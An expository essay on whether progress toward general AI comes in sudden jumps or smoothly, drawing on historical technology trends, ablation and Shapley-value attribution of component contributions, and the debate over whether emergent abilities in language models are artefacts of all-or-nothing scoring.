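One common reason for expecting jumps is that steady technical progress may cross a threshold where the payoff suddenly rises. Boats may improve a little every year, but at some point one can reach the next island. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that people will see the payoff coming and work harder to reach it. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and guns would become a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend more and more on a faster gun, until it cost nearly a hundred times as much to produce. Buyers would then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly jump.

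AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument seems to require that people know roughly where the threshold is. For example, people won't spend a hundred times more on a faster gun without some reason to think that 500 metres per second matters. *Missing gear for intelligence* also raises the question of whether people know where the threshold is.

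The argument also allows technical measures to jump. In the gun example, manufacturers' heavy effort on speed keeps value for money smooth, but speed itself may rise abruptly. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that they advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They did not clearly improve the energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. The memory team's score is more like bullet speed than value for money, so the team could see months of flat scores followed by a jump even if Christiano is right about the economy.

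Some people expect AI to "start high", meaning that even the first working version will be powerful. New technologies do start high on some measures. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build an albatross-sized one first. AI Impacts replies that such measures are almost never important. If people care about an outcome, they have usually been pursuing it by other means, so a broader measure already exists, and the new technology would have to show a jump on that measure too. An AI with some revolutionary new trait would affect even old measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

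To find out how often jumps happen, AI Impacts collected data on 38 trends, including bridge spans, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. It called a jump large if it equalled at least a century of progress at the previous rate. Fifteen of the trends had at least one large jump, and in twelve of those at least one was also a clear break from the earlier pattern. The researchers treat twelve out of 38 as a loose upper bound, because they had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, large and clear jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average. AI Impacts had also investigated seven of the technologies listed as plausible big jumps in a forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, and had found jumps in three. A commenter on the post thought that the true base rate was substantially lower than three in seven,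 because some entries, such as robotics, are broad categories that contain many technologies, not all of which jumped.

These counts exclude the first time a measure rises above zero. AI Impacts considers those cases separately because every new measure has one. The omission is important for judging a half-built mind, since people who believe in thresholds predict a long period near zero followed by a rise. They could accept that jumps are rare in established trends and say that the trend for general intelligence has not yet begun.

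### Smooth inputs and sudden outputs

Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano was that a slightly worse version may well come first and still be nearly useless. He said there was a nuclear pile almost able to sustain a chain reaction "one hour earlier" than the first one that could. People had experimented with nuclear systems before that, but had got little net power out of them. He made the same point with the Wright brothers' prototypes.

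Yudkowsky also compared a pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 others on average with one in which each produces 1.001. If both start with a million neutrons and nothing else changes, after 10,000 generations the first pile will have about 45 left and the second will have about 22 billion, even though the two rates differ by only 0.2%. He thinks self-improving AI could behave the same way, so a system that is mediocre at self-improvement might precede a very good one by days rather than years.

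The reactor shows that smooth inputs do not guarantee smooth outputs, but not that intelligence works the same way. The history of flight gives some support to both men. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed that the record-holding ocean liner reached in 1909. It would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. By 1919, when one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, aeroplanes had become much faster, and the first non-stop flight averaged about four times the speed of the best liner.

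Speed and range could both improve steadily without producing an Atlantic record, because an aeroplane with half the necessary range cannot set one. For sixteen years, anyone who judged aeroplanes by that record would have seen only failure, even though measuring speed and range separately would have shown progress almost every year.

Observers could sometimes have predicted the jump. The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957, flew without power for most of its journey. Grace points out that such a missile has to travel very fast to cross an ocean, at about 7,000 knots by a simple calculation, so the first one had to be far faster than any aeroplane of its day. Someone tracking rocket speeds could have foreseen that the speed record would jump once rockets had enough range. This required knowing which quantities mattered and what values they had to reach, and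 nobody has a comparable calculation for general intelligence.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

Suppose the gradualists are right, and the memory team's agent scores 40 in January, 44 in February, 48 in March and 52 in April. Each month the team adds one component and also trains the agent on more data. The curve would look the same whether the components or the data had produced all of the gain. One component might even be harmful, and the extra data could be hiding the damage.

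A better overall measure would not fix this. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls as the technology improves, or how the quality of the results changes when resources are held fixed. Yudkowsky agreed the first would be a "cool thing to measure", though he doubted it was relevant to anything important. Either measure would combine the effects of every change engineers had made, so it could improve steadily even if half of those changes did nothing.

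Brooks's practice of adding one layer at a time would help, because the team would know what had changed between two tests. But the measured benefit of each component would still depend on the order in which the team added them. Suppose a planner alone raises the score by 2 points, a memory alone by nothing, and the two together by 8. A team that builds the planner first will see the memory add 6 points and keep it, while a team that builds the memory first will see no gain and may discard the memory before the planner is ready.

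## The view that a part's contribution can be measured inside the whole

People who hold the attribution view don't see it as a problem that the memory in the last example is worth either 6 points or nothing. They want engineers to measure a component's contribution in more than one setting and report the settings with the results.

### From one part at a time to every combination

The simplest method is to start with a basic system, add one component at a time and record each gain. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls this "add-one-in". The alternative, "leave-one-out", is to remove one component from the full system, measure the drop, and put it back before removing another. With add-one-in, the gains always sum to the total improvement, but the size of each gain depends on the order in which the components are added. Leave-one-out avoids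 this dependence on order, but the drops can sum to more or less than the total improvement, as happened with the yeast and the resting time.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) used both methods on a robot that drives around and handles objects. The researchers added four groups of components in an order suggested by the basic robot's failures. Because the gains might depend on that order, they then removed each group from the full system. The full robot succeeded in 47 of 100 test episodes. It succeeded in 35 without the ability to adjust the position of its base, 39 without its library of skills, 40 without gripper adjustments, and 41 without its visual memory. Adjusting the base had also brought a large gain when the researchers added it, so here the two methods gave the same answer about which part mattered most.

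Each method still tests a component in only one setting at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if a search tool helps only when a summariser shortens its results, removing the tool from the full system shows only what it contributes with the summariser present.

A full factorial experiment tests every combination of components. If each of n components can be present or absent, there are 2^n combinations, which is 16 for four components, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. This is manageable for small systems, and *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five agent components. The results include every gain, drop and interaction. But measuring an interaction between two components takes four scores, while a drop takes two. If the random errors in the scores are independent and equally large, measuring the interaction as precisely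 as the drop takes twice as many runs of each combination.

Some designs need fewer runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested which of four aids helped a coding agent set up scientific software. The experiment used eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that no interaction between two aids could distort the average effect of any single aid. But this design mixes the interactions with one another. If the aids are A, B, C and D, it cannot distinguish an interaction between A and B from one between C and D. The eight combinations also left out the one the researchers expected to work best, so they ran it separately.

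### Averaging over every order

A table of 1,024 scores is hard to use. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had published a way to reduce such a table to one number per component, although he was thinking about how players who cooperate in a game should divide their winnings. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the amount the player can expect to add to a group formed at random. Players join one at a time, and a player's value is the average gain they bring on joining, taken over all possible orders.

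The planner and the memory can arrive in two orders. If the planner comes first, it adds 2 points and the memory adds 6. If the memory comes first, it adds nothing and the planner adds 8. The planner's Shapley value is therefore 5 and the memory's is 3, which together make up the agent's 8 points. In general, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

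where the symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of components.
- S is a set of components that does not include i. It may be empty.
- |S| is the number of components in S.
- v(S) is the score of the system when it has only the components in S.
- S ∪ {i} is the same set with i added.
- Σ means adding up the results for every possible S.
- An exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By convention, 0! is 1.

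The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the gain from adding i to S.

The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four of these properties. The components' values sum to the total gain. Components that make the same difference to every combination get the same value, and a component that never makes a difference gets zero. If a team adds the scores from two tests, each component's value for the combined score is the sum of its values for the separate tests.

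These properties are good for sharing credit, but the team may instead be deciding whether to keep the memory in the finished agent. For that decision, it needs to know that removing the memory would lower the score by 6 points. The memory's Shapley value is 3, which also takes into account what the memory contributes without a planner, a setup nobody intends to use.

For larger systems, engineers can estimate the values from a random sample of orders. A hundred random orders of twenty components require testing at most 1,902 different combinations, compared with more than a million for the exact answer.

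### Three small cases

Suppose an agent scores 1 if it has a planner, a memory and a controller, and 0 if it lacks any of them. If they are added one at a time, the score stays at 0 until the last one raises it to 1, so whichever component comes last appears to contribute the whole score. Removing any one of them from the complete agent reduces the score to 0. Each component is last in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across all orders, is 1/3.

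Suppose an agent needs a memory and has two, either of which would be enough. Removing one makes no difference because the other takes over, so a team that ablated each one separately might wrongly conclude that it could delete both. Whichever memory is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/2.

In the last case, either component alone raises the score from 0 to 1, but the two together leave it at 0. They might be two safety checks that each catch errors but block each other's corrections. Each component raises the score by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is the average of these effects, which is zero, the same as for a component that does nothing. The average doesn't show that each component's effect changes sign when the other is present, or that the agent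 would do better with exactly one of them.

| Case | First component added | Last component added | One component removed from the full system | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three components, all required | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| Two interchangeable components | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two components that cancel out | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The interaction formula from the loaf example shows the cancellation, because it gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 here but would give zero for two useless components. A team that reports Shapley values should therefore report the interactions as well.

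Real systems can combine these patterns. In one of Shapley's examples, each person owns one glove, and only a left-right pair can be sold, for one dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the left glove is worth 2/3 of a dollar and each right glove 1/6. Removing the left glove loses the dollar, but removing one right glove loses nothing. An agent with one planner and two interchangeable memories would give the same numbers.

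Interchangeable parts also make contributions hard to measure in practice. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares ways to divide credit among cooperating language models. In one case, the reference method credited two roles with 3.0 and 11.0, but leave-one-out gave them 0.0 and 8.0. The paper also considers systems in which every agent has an identical clone. Leave-one-out fails in these systems because each agent's clone can do its work.

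### Before and after the system is complete

A required component, like a switch in the lamp wired in series, may be easy to validate once the system is complete but impossible to validate before then. Testing more combinations before then does not help. If a mind requires ten components and a team has built nine, the team could test all 512 combinations of those nine and score zero every time, so all nine would have Shapley values of zero.

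The threshold view and the attribution view can therefore both be right, but this does not help a team that has to decide now unless it can find a stand-in for the missing component. For example, a person could do the planner's job for a few dozen tasks while the team measures whether the memory helps.

Even in a complete system, a weak component can hide the value of a good one. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, tested an agent that invests in a simulated market with three hidden states, one of them a crisis. A detector estimates the current state, a generator uses the estimate to produce possible future returns, and an allocator chooses the investments. Although the detector was poor, giving the generator the true state changed the agent's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the volatility of returns) by only 0.041, with a margin of error of 0.153. The generator was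 losing the information, and its output contained only 29% of the true difference in average returns between good times and crises. Bypassing the generator raised the ratio by 0.68.

Alzahrani records a result like the detector's as "unresolved" when a later component could be masking the benefit. The team with the memory module could adopt this rule, but it should not apply it to every disappointing result, because then no component would ever fail. The rule requires the team to name the component it suspects. If the team suspects that the planner isn't using the memory, it can replace the planner and rerun the test.

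An experiment can also be too small to show whether interactions contribute. Alzahrani tested all eight combinations of repairs to the generator's three outputs and estimated that interactions accounted for 55% of the total benefit, but with only six simulated runs per combination, the interval around that estimate included zero.

### Scoring the modules of a language-model agent

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied Shapley values to agents much like the one in the running example. Each agent had four modules, all run by language models. The planning module divided a task into steps, the reasoning module worked out what to do next, the action module issued the command, and the reflection module looked for mistakes after something went wrong. The researchers started with the same small model, Llama 3 8B, in every module, then substituted a second model in every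 possible selection of modules and recorded the success rate of each of the 16 combinations. They repeated this with nine test models and more than 1,500 tasks, including online shopping, mathematics, formal proofs and robot control.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four modules, the success rate on mathematics rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. The Shapley values divide this gain into 44.2 points for action, 13.1 for reasoning, 4.2 for reflection and 3.8 for planning. On tasks that involved operating a computer by typing commands, the same model gained 59.8 points, with 45.8 from reasoning and only 7.1 from action. A module's value therefore depends on the task as well as on the other modules.

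On algebra problems, the agent scored 21.6% with the small model in every module. When the researchers used Claude for planning alone, the score fell slightly to 18.4%, although Yang and colleagues describe this as an improvement. With Claude handling both planning and action, the agent scored 63.2%, and when Claude also did the reasoning, it scored 78.0%. A team making one change at a time might have upgraded the planner first, seen the lower score, and undone the change.

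The researchers also used the Shapley values to choose the best model for each module. On shopping tasks, the resulting agent succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the best agent that used the same test model in every module. On mathematics, the chosen combination scored 83.8%, below the 86.6% that Qwen2.5 achieved by itself. High average values are a useful guide to which parts to combine, but they don't guarantee that those parts will work best together.

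As a check, Yang and colleagues took 238 algebra problems that agents had solved and split the work into 2,180 single steps. Each test model did these steps in isolation, and another language model rated the answers. Models with higher ratings tended to have higher Shapley values, with correlations of 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. This is some evidence that testing a part in isolation can predict its value inside the whole, at least when the rest of the system already exists. But with only nine models, a measured correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true one anywhere from just above zero to about 0.92. Strong models may also do well on both measures simply because they are strong at everything.

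Reflection's value ranged from −4.0 to +6.9 points across all the models and types of task, while action's was as high as 66. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for reflection's poor result. Task success may be a poor measure of how well a model thinks about its mistakes, and a model that examines its own errors without new information may not find what caused them. They left reflection out of the comparison with the separate ratings, partly because its effect on success was so small.

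The result also calls for caution because the researchers replaced a weak model in the reflection module with a stronger one but never removed the module. A value near zero therefore means the stronger model was hardly better at this job. An agent with no reflection at all might have done much worse.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared two ways of measuring each agent's contribution to a team of four to six, removing the agent and swapping its model for another. Removal tests whether the team can do without an agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, in a team where a coordinator assigned the work, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents, especially the coordinator, whose absence could stop the system from running. Swapping models, which tests where the choice of model matters, spread the credit much more evenly. Evenness rose from 0.58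 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfectly equal division.

In these experiments, leave-one-out identified the most important agents about as well as methods that tested many combinations, while using 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer resources. The agents had different roles, so there was less risk of the problem clones cause. Lu and colleagues also tried a method that used even fewer resources, in which a language model predicted the effect of removing an agent. On the Minecraft task, 30–52% of its predictions were wrong, mostly because it wrongly predicted that the smaller team would succeed.

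### Information that no part carries alone

Shapley values divide credit for a result. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026), Riedl and Rosas propose a related way to decide whether a result is emergent. They argue that people should call a system emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone.

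Their method builds on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, partial information decomposition divides the total into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Here I(X₁, X₂; Y) is the information the two parts together provide about Y. Red, the redundant information, is available from either part. Un₁ is available only from X₁, and Un₂ only from X₂. Syn, the synergistic information, is available only from both together. If two sensors always give the same correct reading, all the information is redundant. In an XOR gate with random inputs, one input alone gives no information about the output, but the two together determine it, so the full bit of information about the output is synergistic.

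An XOR gate is therefore emergent by this criterion, although Chalmers mentioned such gates as a trivial case. The criterion is definite enough to argue about, but it is easy to satisfy. Meeting it does not imply that an ability will appear suddenly or unpredictably, and synergy is not always useful. Riedl had earlier studied groups of ten language-model agents that tried to guess numbers adding up to a hidden total. Synergy alone did not predict how well a group would do. Groups did better when they also had redundancy, which here meant that the agents were pursuing the same goal.

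Most of the evidence from inside language models comes from Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues' *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026). They studied attention heads, the units a transformer uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. They recorded how strongly each head responded as a model wrote 100-token answers, then calculated the synergy and redundancy between every pair. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested, synergy was most prominent in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, a model with public snapshots from different stages of its training, this pattern was absent when training began and formed gradually.

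The researchers then found that disabling the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than disabling heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also hurt the models' performance in mathematics more than adding it to random or redundant heads. In another experiment, they trained only half of a small model's heads at a time. Training the synergistic half helped the most when the model was rewarded for correct answers, but the choice of heads made no significant difference when it was trained on worked solutions.

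These results suggest that pairwise synergy can help engineers find important parts, but they do not quite meet Riedl and Rosas's criterion. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured the information that pairs of heads carry about their own later activity, not about whether the answer is correct. The interventions link synergy to performance, but they leave some doubt about the cause. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, where noise might be especially harmful for reasons other than synergy.

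Other researchers have found that deleting middle layers reduces performance only slightly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the tests in those studies did not require models to combine information from different sources. Tests that do require this would show whether they are right.

One serious limit of the decomposition is that researchers can measure only three quantities for two parts (what each reveals alone and what they reveal together), which is not enough to determine its four unknowns. They need an additional definition, and they disagree about which to use. For example, an AND gate's output is on only when both inputs are on. If the inputs are random, they provide 0.811 bits about the output together and 0.311 bits each. A common rule sets the redundant information equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. An appendix to Riedl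 and Rosas instead defines synergy as the most that anyone could disclose about the output without revealing anything about either input, which gives 0.311 bits. The gate counts as emergent under both definitions because both amounts are above zero, but comparing the amount of synergy in two systems requires agreeing on a definition first. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose and recommend checking results with at least two.

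The other limit is the number of parts. Two parts require four terms, three require 18, four require 166 and five require 7,579. Six require almost eight million, so Riedl and Rosas recommend the full method only for systems of up to about five parts. For larger systems, researchers usually study pairs or calculate a single figure for the balance between synergy and redundancy. Studying pairs can miss information that depends on larger groups. For example, if three switches are set at random and a light is on only when an odd number of them are on, knowing the positions of any two switches gives no information about the light. Goertzel and Wigmore's mind of ten components is too large for the full decomposition, and studying its pairs could miss the cooperation among many parts that the two authors expect to matter most.

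## Whether sudden gains come from the system or from the way it is scored

The threshold view predicts that a score will stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply. But a steadily improving system can produce the same curve if the test gives marks only for perfect answers. Most of the debate has been about language models, because developers train similar designs at many sizes and can compare the scores.

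### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) based the definition of emergent abilities quoted earlier on other researchers' published results for several families of models. They plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it. On a test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

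One of their cases suggests that a flat score does not always mean a part is missing. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers thought the design or the training objective might be the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change.

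Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. If a long answer earns marks only when it is exactly right, a model can improve a great deal before its score rises. So on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answer. Larger models had lower loss even while their scores were still near chance. They thought the scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. They also could not use the loss to predict the model size at which a score would rise.

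### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task | Logarithm (base 10) of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | −3.01 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.006 | −2.22 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.028 | −1.55 |
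| 0.8 | 8 | 0.107 | −0.97 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 | −0.46 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

On a task with ten independent steps that must all be right, a system whose accuracy per step rises from 50% to 70% has improved a lot, but it still fails the whole task 97 times in 100. Raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises its score on the whole task from 35% to 90%.

The logarithm of the score is a sum with one term for each step:

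log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₁₀

If a new component raises one step from 0.5 to 0.6, it adds 0.08 to this sum, whatever the success rates of the other steps. The ordinary score rises from 0.10% to 0.12% if the other nine steps each succeed half the time, but from 46% to 55% if they each succeed 99% of the time. The interaction formula from the loaf example gives about 9 percentage points for these scores and exactly zero for their logarithms. Some of the interactions that make components hard to judge therefore depend on the scale that engineers choose.

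The logarithm doesn't help if one step has no chance of success. An agent that can't store anything will always fail a step that requires memory, so its overall score is zero, and zero has no logarithm. Its builders could raise its success rate on each of the other nine steps from 0.5 to 0.99 and see no change on either scale.

Very low scores also take many attempts to measure. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a team that makes 1,000 attempts has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no successes. Suppose one step's success rate rises from 50% to 60%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with the usual 5% significance test. If each of the other nine steps succeeds half the time, the team needs about 440,000 attempts with each version of the system. If each succeeds 99% of the time, it needs about 470. If the team can score the improved step separately, it needs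 only about 390, whatever the success rates of the other steps.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that scoring explains the jumps. They started from the observation that a model's average loss per token (a word, part of a word or group of digits) tends to fall smoothly as the model grows. In their illustration, a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. For an answer of k tokens, this gives

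- probability of getting one token right: p = exp(−(N/c)^α)
- probability of getting the whole answer right: about p^k
- average number of wrong tokens: about k(1 − p)

The second quantity can rise sharply while the third falls steadily. The formula for a whole answer assumes that errors in different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are not independent, but the formula still reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

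"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains come from the scoring, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score.

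Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models directly, so they analysed published results. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the previously reported jumps appeared under one of two scores. One gives a mark only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used these scores, since most jumps would appear under the most common scores anyway. In a more direct test, the researchers rescored LaMDA's recorded outputs using the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, just by choosing a suitable score.

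The arithmetic experiments are convincing because the answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. They show that a score can jump without a jump in the model's ability, but not that every jump happens this way.

### Thresholds that remain

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that a finer score would not remove. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared the models by their loss on the training text instead of their size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, even if one was smaller and trained on more text.

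On eight of the 12 sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematics problems in both languages), performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and only then improved. The multiple-choice format was probably not the cause, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four sets were harder.

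They then rescored the two exams by the probability the models gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but a model can lower its Brier score without knowing any answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random averages 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss reached the threshold. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score might also have come from spreading its probability more evenly.

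This is good evidence that some thresholds remain under smooth scoring, but the threshold here is a bend in the curve, and performance climbed gradually after it. Du and colleagues used continuous scores only for the two exams. The mathematics problems take several steps and earn a mark only for the right final answer, so the ten-step calculation might explain why their scores start flat. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also describes discontinuous changes in small models, measured inside the network.

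Luck could produce another kind of jump. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same design and data can turn out differently. Suppose every run scores either 5% or 85%, and the chance of scoring 85% is 10% at the smallest of five model sizes, then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% as size increases. The average over many runs rises steadily, from 13% to 29%, 45%, 61% and 77%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might see 5%, 5%, 5%, 85% and 85%, and might see the jump at a different size if it repeated the experiment.

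The two groups of models in this example really do differ, so the scoring did not create the jump, but the point where it appears is little evidence of how size affects performance. Luck can also mislead a team that tests components. If it trains one agent with a new component and one without, a difference of 80 points could come entirely from the random starting numbers. The team would need to train each version several times and compare how often each succeeds.

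### Which score matters

People often care most about the all-or-nothing score. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with only four of its five digits right. Havlík reads Schaeffer and colleagues as arguing that an ability should not count as emergent just because an all-or-nothing score is hard to predict, since the ability may be more predictable on a continuous score. They do not object to all-or-nothing scores themselves.

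A smooth score is useful to engineers only if it tracks the result they want, and edit distance can track it poorly. If the correct sum is 5,731, the answers 5,732 and 9,731 each have one wrong digit and so the same edit distance, but one is off by 1 and the other by 4,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that when models unscramble the letters of a word, edit distance correlates only weakly with the number of exactly right answers. The paper also tests a measure that uses another neural network to rate how similar the answer is to the correct word. This measure also correlates weakly, and converting it back into a prediction of exact answers would be too noisy to be useful.

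An accurate score for each token may not determine how many complete answers are right. Suppose one model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others. Another gets every digit right in half of its answers and every digit wrong in the rest. Both get 50% of the digits right, but the first gets about 3% of complete answers right and the second gets 50%. To forecast how many complete answers will be right, researchers need to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

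The team with the memory module should count completed errands when deciding whether the agent is ready for customers. When deciding whether to keep the module in an unfinished agent, the team would learn more by checking whether the agent retrieves the right facts and uses them. But once it can, the team should also check whether agents with better retrieval complete more errands.

### Smooth measures can bend too

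The trend in loss, the smooth measure in most of these studies, can also change abruptly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's models predict text before any later training. Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by this measure, called perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token.

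In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for 13 models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 per year. From February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 per year, seven times as fast. The loss is not scored as all-or-nothing, so the acceleration must have another cause.

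A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. If so, the bend reflects when the company used its improvements and need not mean that they depended on one another. The way the gains were measured may also contribute to the bend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a worry that the figures do not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. He also notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, although he doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact.

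The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that two other continuous measures, both broad indices of AI capability, stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. To explain the gap, METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer outputs, which loss does not measure.

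The units used for scoring also matter. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving AI could seem to improve suddenly as its time horizon passed through that range.

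Loss also misses some improvements entirely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that when perplexity stayed the same, the scores of models with publicly available weights on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models. Du and colleagues had found that models with equal loss performed equally well, but they kept the design and training text fixed and did no later training. A team that judged a new reinforcement learning method by loss from the first stage would see no effect, however useful the method was.

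### Changing the size and changing the parts

Most of these experiments compare models of different sizes, or the same model at different stages of training. A small transformer has the same kinds of parts as a large one, so it is more like one of Brooks's simple but complete creatures than like a mind with six of its ten components. The smooth improvement often seen in such models is therefore weak evidence against the threshold view, just as a sharp jump between two sizes would be weak evidence for it.

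A missing component can also make success impossible, which a smaller size normally doesn't. Language models of this kind give every possible token at least a tiny probability, so even a very weak model has some chance of producing the right answer. This is why Schaeffer and colleagues could find signs of ability in small models by asking more questions. An agent without a planner may have no chance on some steps, and then no number of trials of the whole task will reveal improvements elsewhere. Its builders could still score the other steps separately, but those scores will also be zero if each step requires every component, as an extreme version of the threshold view holds.

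Wei and colleagues do list some techniques, which count as components here, that help only in models above a certain size. Getting models to write out their reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions harmed those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at around 100 billion. However, another group soon made a similar method work in smaller models of a different design. A team that tried either technique only on a small model might have rejected it. The results show that these techniques needed a larger or different model, but not that they also needed several other missing techniques.

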